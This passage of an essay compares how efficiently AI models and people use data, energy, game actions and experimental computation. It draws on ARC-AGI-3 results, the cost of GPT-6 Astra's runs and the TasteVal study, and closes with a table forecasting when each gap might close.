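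That fall in cost doesn't show how much data the models needed beforehand. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Mithil Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on only about 1,000 puzzles, including the test puzzles with their answers hidden. Training took an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model solved 44% of the public test set, more than many large language models, but only 7% of the second version of the test. So a network can learn some abstract puzzles without trillions of tokens, though a person needs no training set of puzzles.

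Faisal reports that the top score on that second version in ARC Prize's contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. The winning programs are open source and run offline, so they could not use a frontier model in a data centre.

AI models have improved very quickly on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where the score depends on how few actions a player needs. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% in a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories.

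ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public on the games. In the second setup, Astra took fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. Astra tended to be efficient once it had understood a game, whereas ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could win. Astra's notes recorded objects, positions and plans in a compact algebra of its own.

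ARC Prize now compares systems with the median person, a less demanding standard than the second-best person on each level, which it used originally. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original standard rewarded luck, because in at least one level a player's first choice could make it impossible to finish in the fewest possible actions. The median is a fairer measure of typical human ability, but some people may still be more efficient than Astra.

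Astra used actions efficiently, but it was far more expensive than human players. The 99.9% run cost $18,817. ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they completed, so the same money would have paid for more than 1,000 completed games. The test has only dozens. People took about ten minutes per game, and a brain uses 3.3 watt-hours in that time. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's energy use. If the whole price had gone on AI computing at $1.37 per kilowatt-hour, it would have covered almost 14,000 kilowatt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 78 years. Astra probably used less than that, because the price likely includes a profit, but a person almost certainly used far less energy than Astra to learn the same games.

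More reasoning sometimes made the test cheaper. In the standard setup, Astra scored only 38.6% at medium effort, and that run cost $48,000, almost twice as much as the one at maximum effort. More careful reasoning probably saved moves, each of which costs money. Preserving the model's reasoning cut token use by 49% on games it won in both setups. A better way of using a model can therefore make it considerably more efficient without changing its training.

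Experiments in research are like actions in a game, and each one can take a lot of computation. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and 24 recruited experts. The participants designed experiments and drew conclusions, while the same coding agent ran everyone's experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computation 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, which implies that they overtook the best experts around the middle of 2026.

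This is the result that matters most for the companies' plan to have automated researchers find a better way to learn, because computation for experiments is one of the main limits on that search. Still, the tasks were short enough for people to complete in a study, and a model can choose good experiments within a known field without being able to think of a new field. Opus 5.5 could also draw on all the text about machine learning it was trained on, and *TasteVal* doesn't count that training.

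### When the gaps would close

Training the largest models of 2026 probably took about 100,000 times as much energy as one brain uses by the age of 20. If training methods improve by 1.9 to 2.8 times a year and chips by 1.4 times, a company could train a model as good as the best of 2026 with that brain's energy sometime between 2035 and 2039. By then, the training would take less than 10²⁴ FLOP, the central estimate for a human lifetime, so the forecast assumes that software will at least match the brain's efficiency in learning. Actual training runs could keep using more energy in the meantime, because companies will want better models than those of 2026.

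There is no comparable trend for data. The fixed-data experiments started from different baselines, so the step from 5 to 10 times is not a yearly rate. To close a 50,000-fold gap in five years, developers would have to cut the data needed almost ninefold every year, or 16-fold for a millionfold gap. Even if the best savings so far worked at full scale, they would cover only about one year of that progress. Halving the data every year would not close either gap until the 2040s. Human-like data efficiency within a few years would therefore require a new learning method, or much better use of known methods than anyone has demonstrated.

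| Gap between machines and people | Size in late 2026 | Rate of closing | Date implied | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per operation | 50 times (0.5 to 5,000) | 1.4 times a year | about 2038 (already closed to 2052) | Carlsmith's estimates hold, and chips keep improving |
| Energy for a short written answer | None | Already closed | Before 2026 | The answer is as good as a person's |
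| Energy to train a model of 2026 quality | about 100,000 times | 2.7 to 3.9 times a year | 2035 to 2039 | Gains in training methods continue at frontier scale |
| Words needed in training | 50,000 to 1 million times | No measured trend; savings of 5 to 10 times in small tests | None | A date would require a yearly rate |
| Actions needed to learn a short new game | None | From under 1% to 99.9% in six months | September 2026 | Pretraining doesn't count as experience |
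| Computation for AI experiments | None; the model leads by 2.3 times | Doubling every 3 months | Mid-2026 | The eight tasks are typical of research |
| Practice needed for a lasting new skill | Large but not measured | Unknown | None | A date would require a direct test |
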